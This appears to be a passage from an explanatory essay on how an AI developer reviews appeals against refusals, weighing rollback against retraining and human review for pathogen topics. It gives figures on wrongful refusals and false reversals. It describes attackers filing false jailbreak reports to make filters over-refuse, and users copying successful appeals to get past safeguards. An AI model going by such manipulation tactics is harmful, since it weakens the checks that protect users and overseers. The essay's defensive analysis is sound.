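More training can sometimes repair a model without a full rollback. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* suggests that a developer can reverse narrowly trained bad behaviour without matching the data that caused it. But the recovery in Mushtaq and colleagues' experiment was incomplete, so restoring a version the company has already tested is safer.

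If a new refusal policy lets the model give out dangerous instructions, the company can roll the policy back, but anyone who already copied the instructions will still have them.

### Subjects that should never loosen automatically

For subjects such as pathogens, an appeal should trigger human review and never lead to looser rules automatically. At a damage ratio of 1,000, the developer would need 285,000 test requests without a failure, and a biological weapon could do far more than 1,000 times the damage of refusing a homework question. The developer would also have to write realistic versions of requests that almost nobody has made. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of safety against attackers who invent new approaches, and attackers have the strongest reason to do that on these subjects.

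People have to decide whether appeals should change the refusal policy, and they can choose to loosen it. Anthropic loosened its biology classifier after experts commented on the new rules, but kept dual-use subjects blocked. Verified access can still give honest specialists answers on those subjects without making the answers available to everyone.

Slow review leaves scientists blocked for months over mistakes the company already knows about. The company can reduce this harm by committing to a deadline for reviewing appeals in these subjects and by publishing how many led to a change. Training on the appeals directly would be faster, but the company would be relying on a safety test that it can't make large enough.

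Developers can tighten a refusal policy faster than they loosen it, since a mistaken block is usually easier to reverse than a dangerous answer. But if every reported jailbreak automatically widened the filter, attackers could use false reports to make the system refuse harmless questions, as Huang and colleagues' experiment showed. Automatic restrictions should therefore expire unless someone reviews and renews them. Otherwise they will accumulate, and users will have to appeal against each one.

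### The next round of appeals

Changing the refusal policy also changes the next month's appeals. Some users stop appealing because the system now answers them. Others who had given up return with harder questions, and people looking for a way around the safeguards test what the new policy allows.

Suppose the update corrects 20% of the wrongful refusals and wrongly answers 0.1% of the requests it used to refuse correctly. With the same appeal rates as before, reviewers would make 3,600 correct reversals and about 475 false ones. If news of the change then spreads and the appeal rate for correct refusals doubles from 1% to 2%, false reversals would also double, to about 950. The false reversal rate would reach 21%, compared with 9.5% before the update, even though the reviewers are no less careful and the update worked as intended.

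Users also learn what works on the system, and a cue such as clinical wording becomes weaker evidence once people copy it. Published decisions can also serve as templates. Yao and colleagues found that past cases had the most influence on near-copies, so someone who imitates a successful appeal may benefit from it far more than someone with an honest but unusual question.

The developer has to repeat its measurements after each release. A fixed set of test cases shows whether the new version is better than the old one on the same requests, but only a fresh audit sample shows how it handles what people ask now. The developer should also remeasure its reviewers' error rates, since the remaining appeals are probably harder to judge, and recheck stored decisions made under the old rules.

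These measurements take time, so the developer shouldn't start the next round of training as soon as new reversals arrive. If it changes the policy every week, reviewers may be deciding appeals under one version while users respond to another, and nobody will be able to tell which change caused a rise in wrongful answers.
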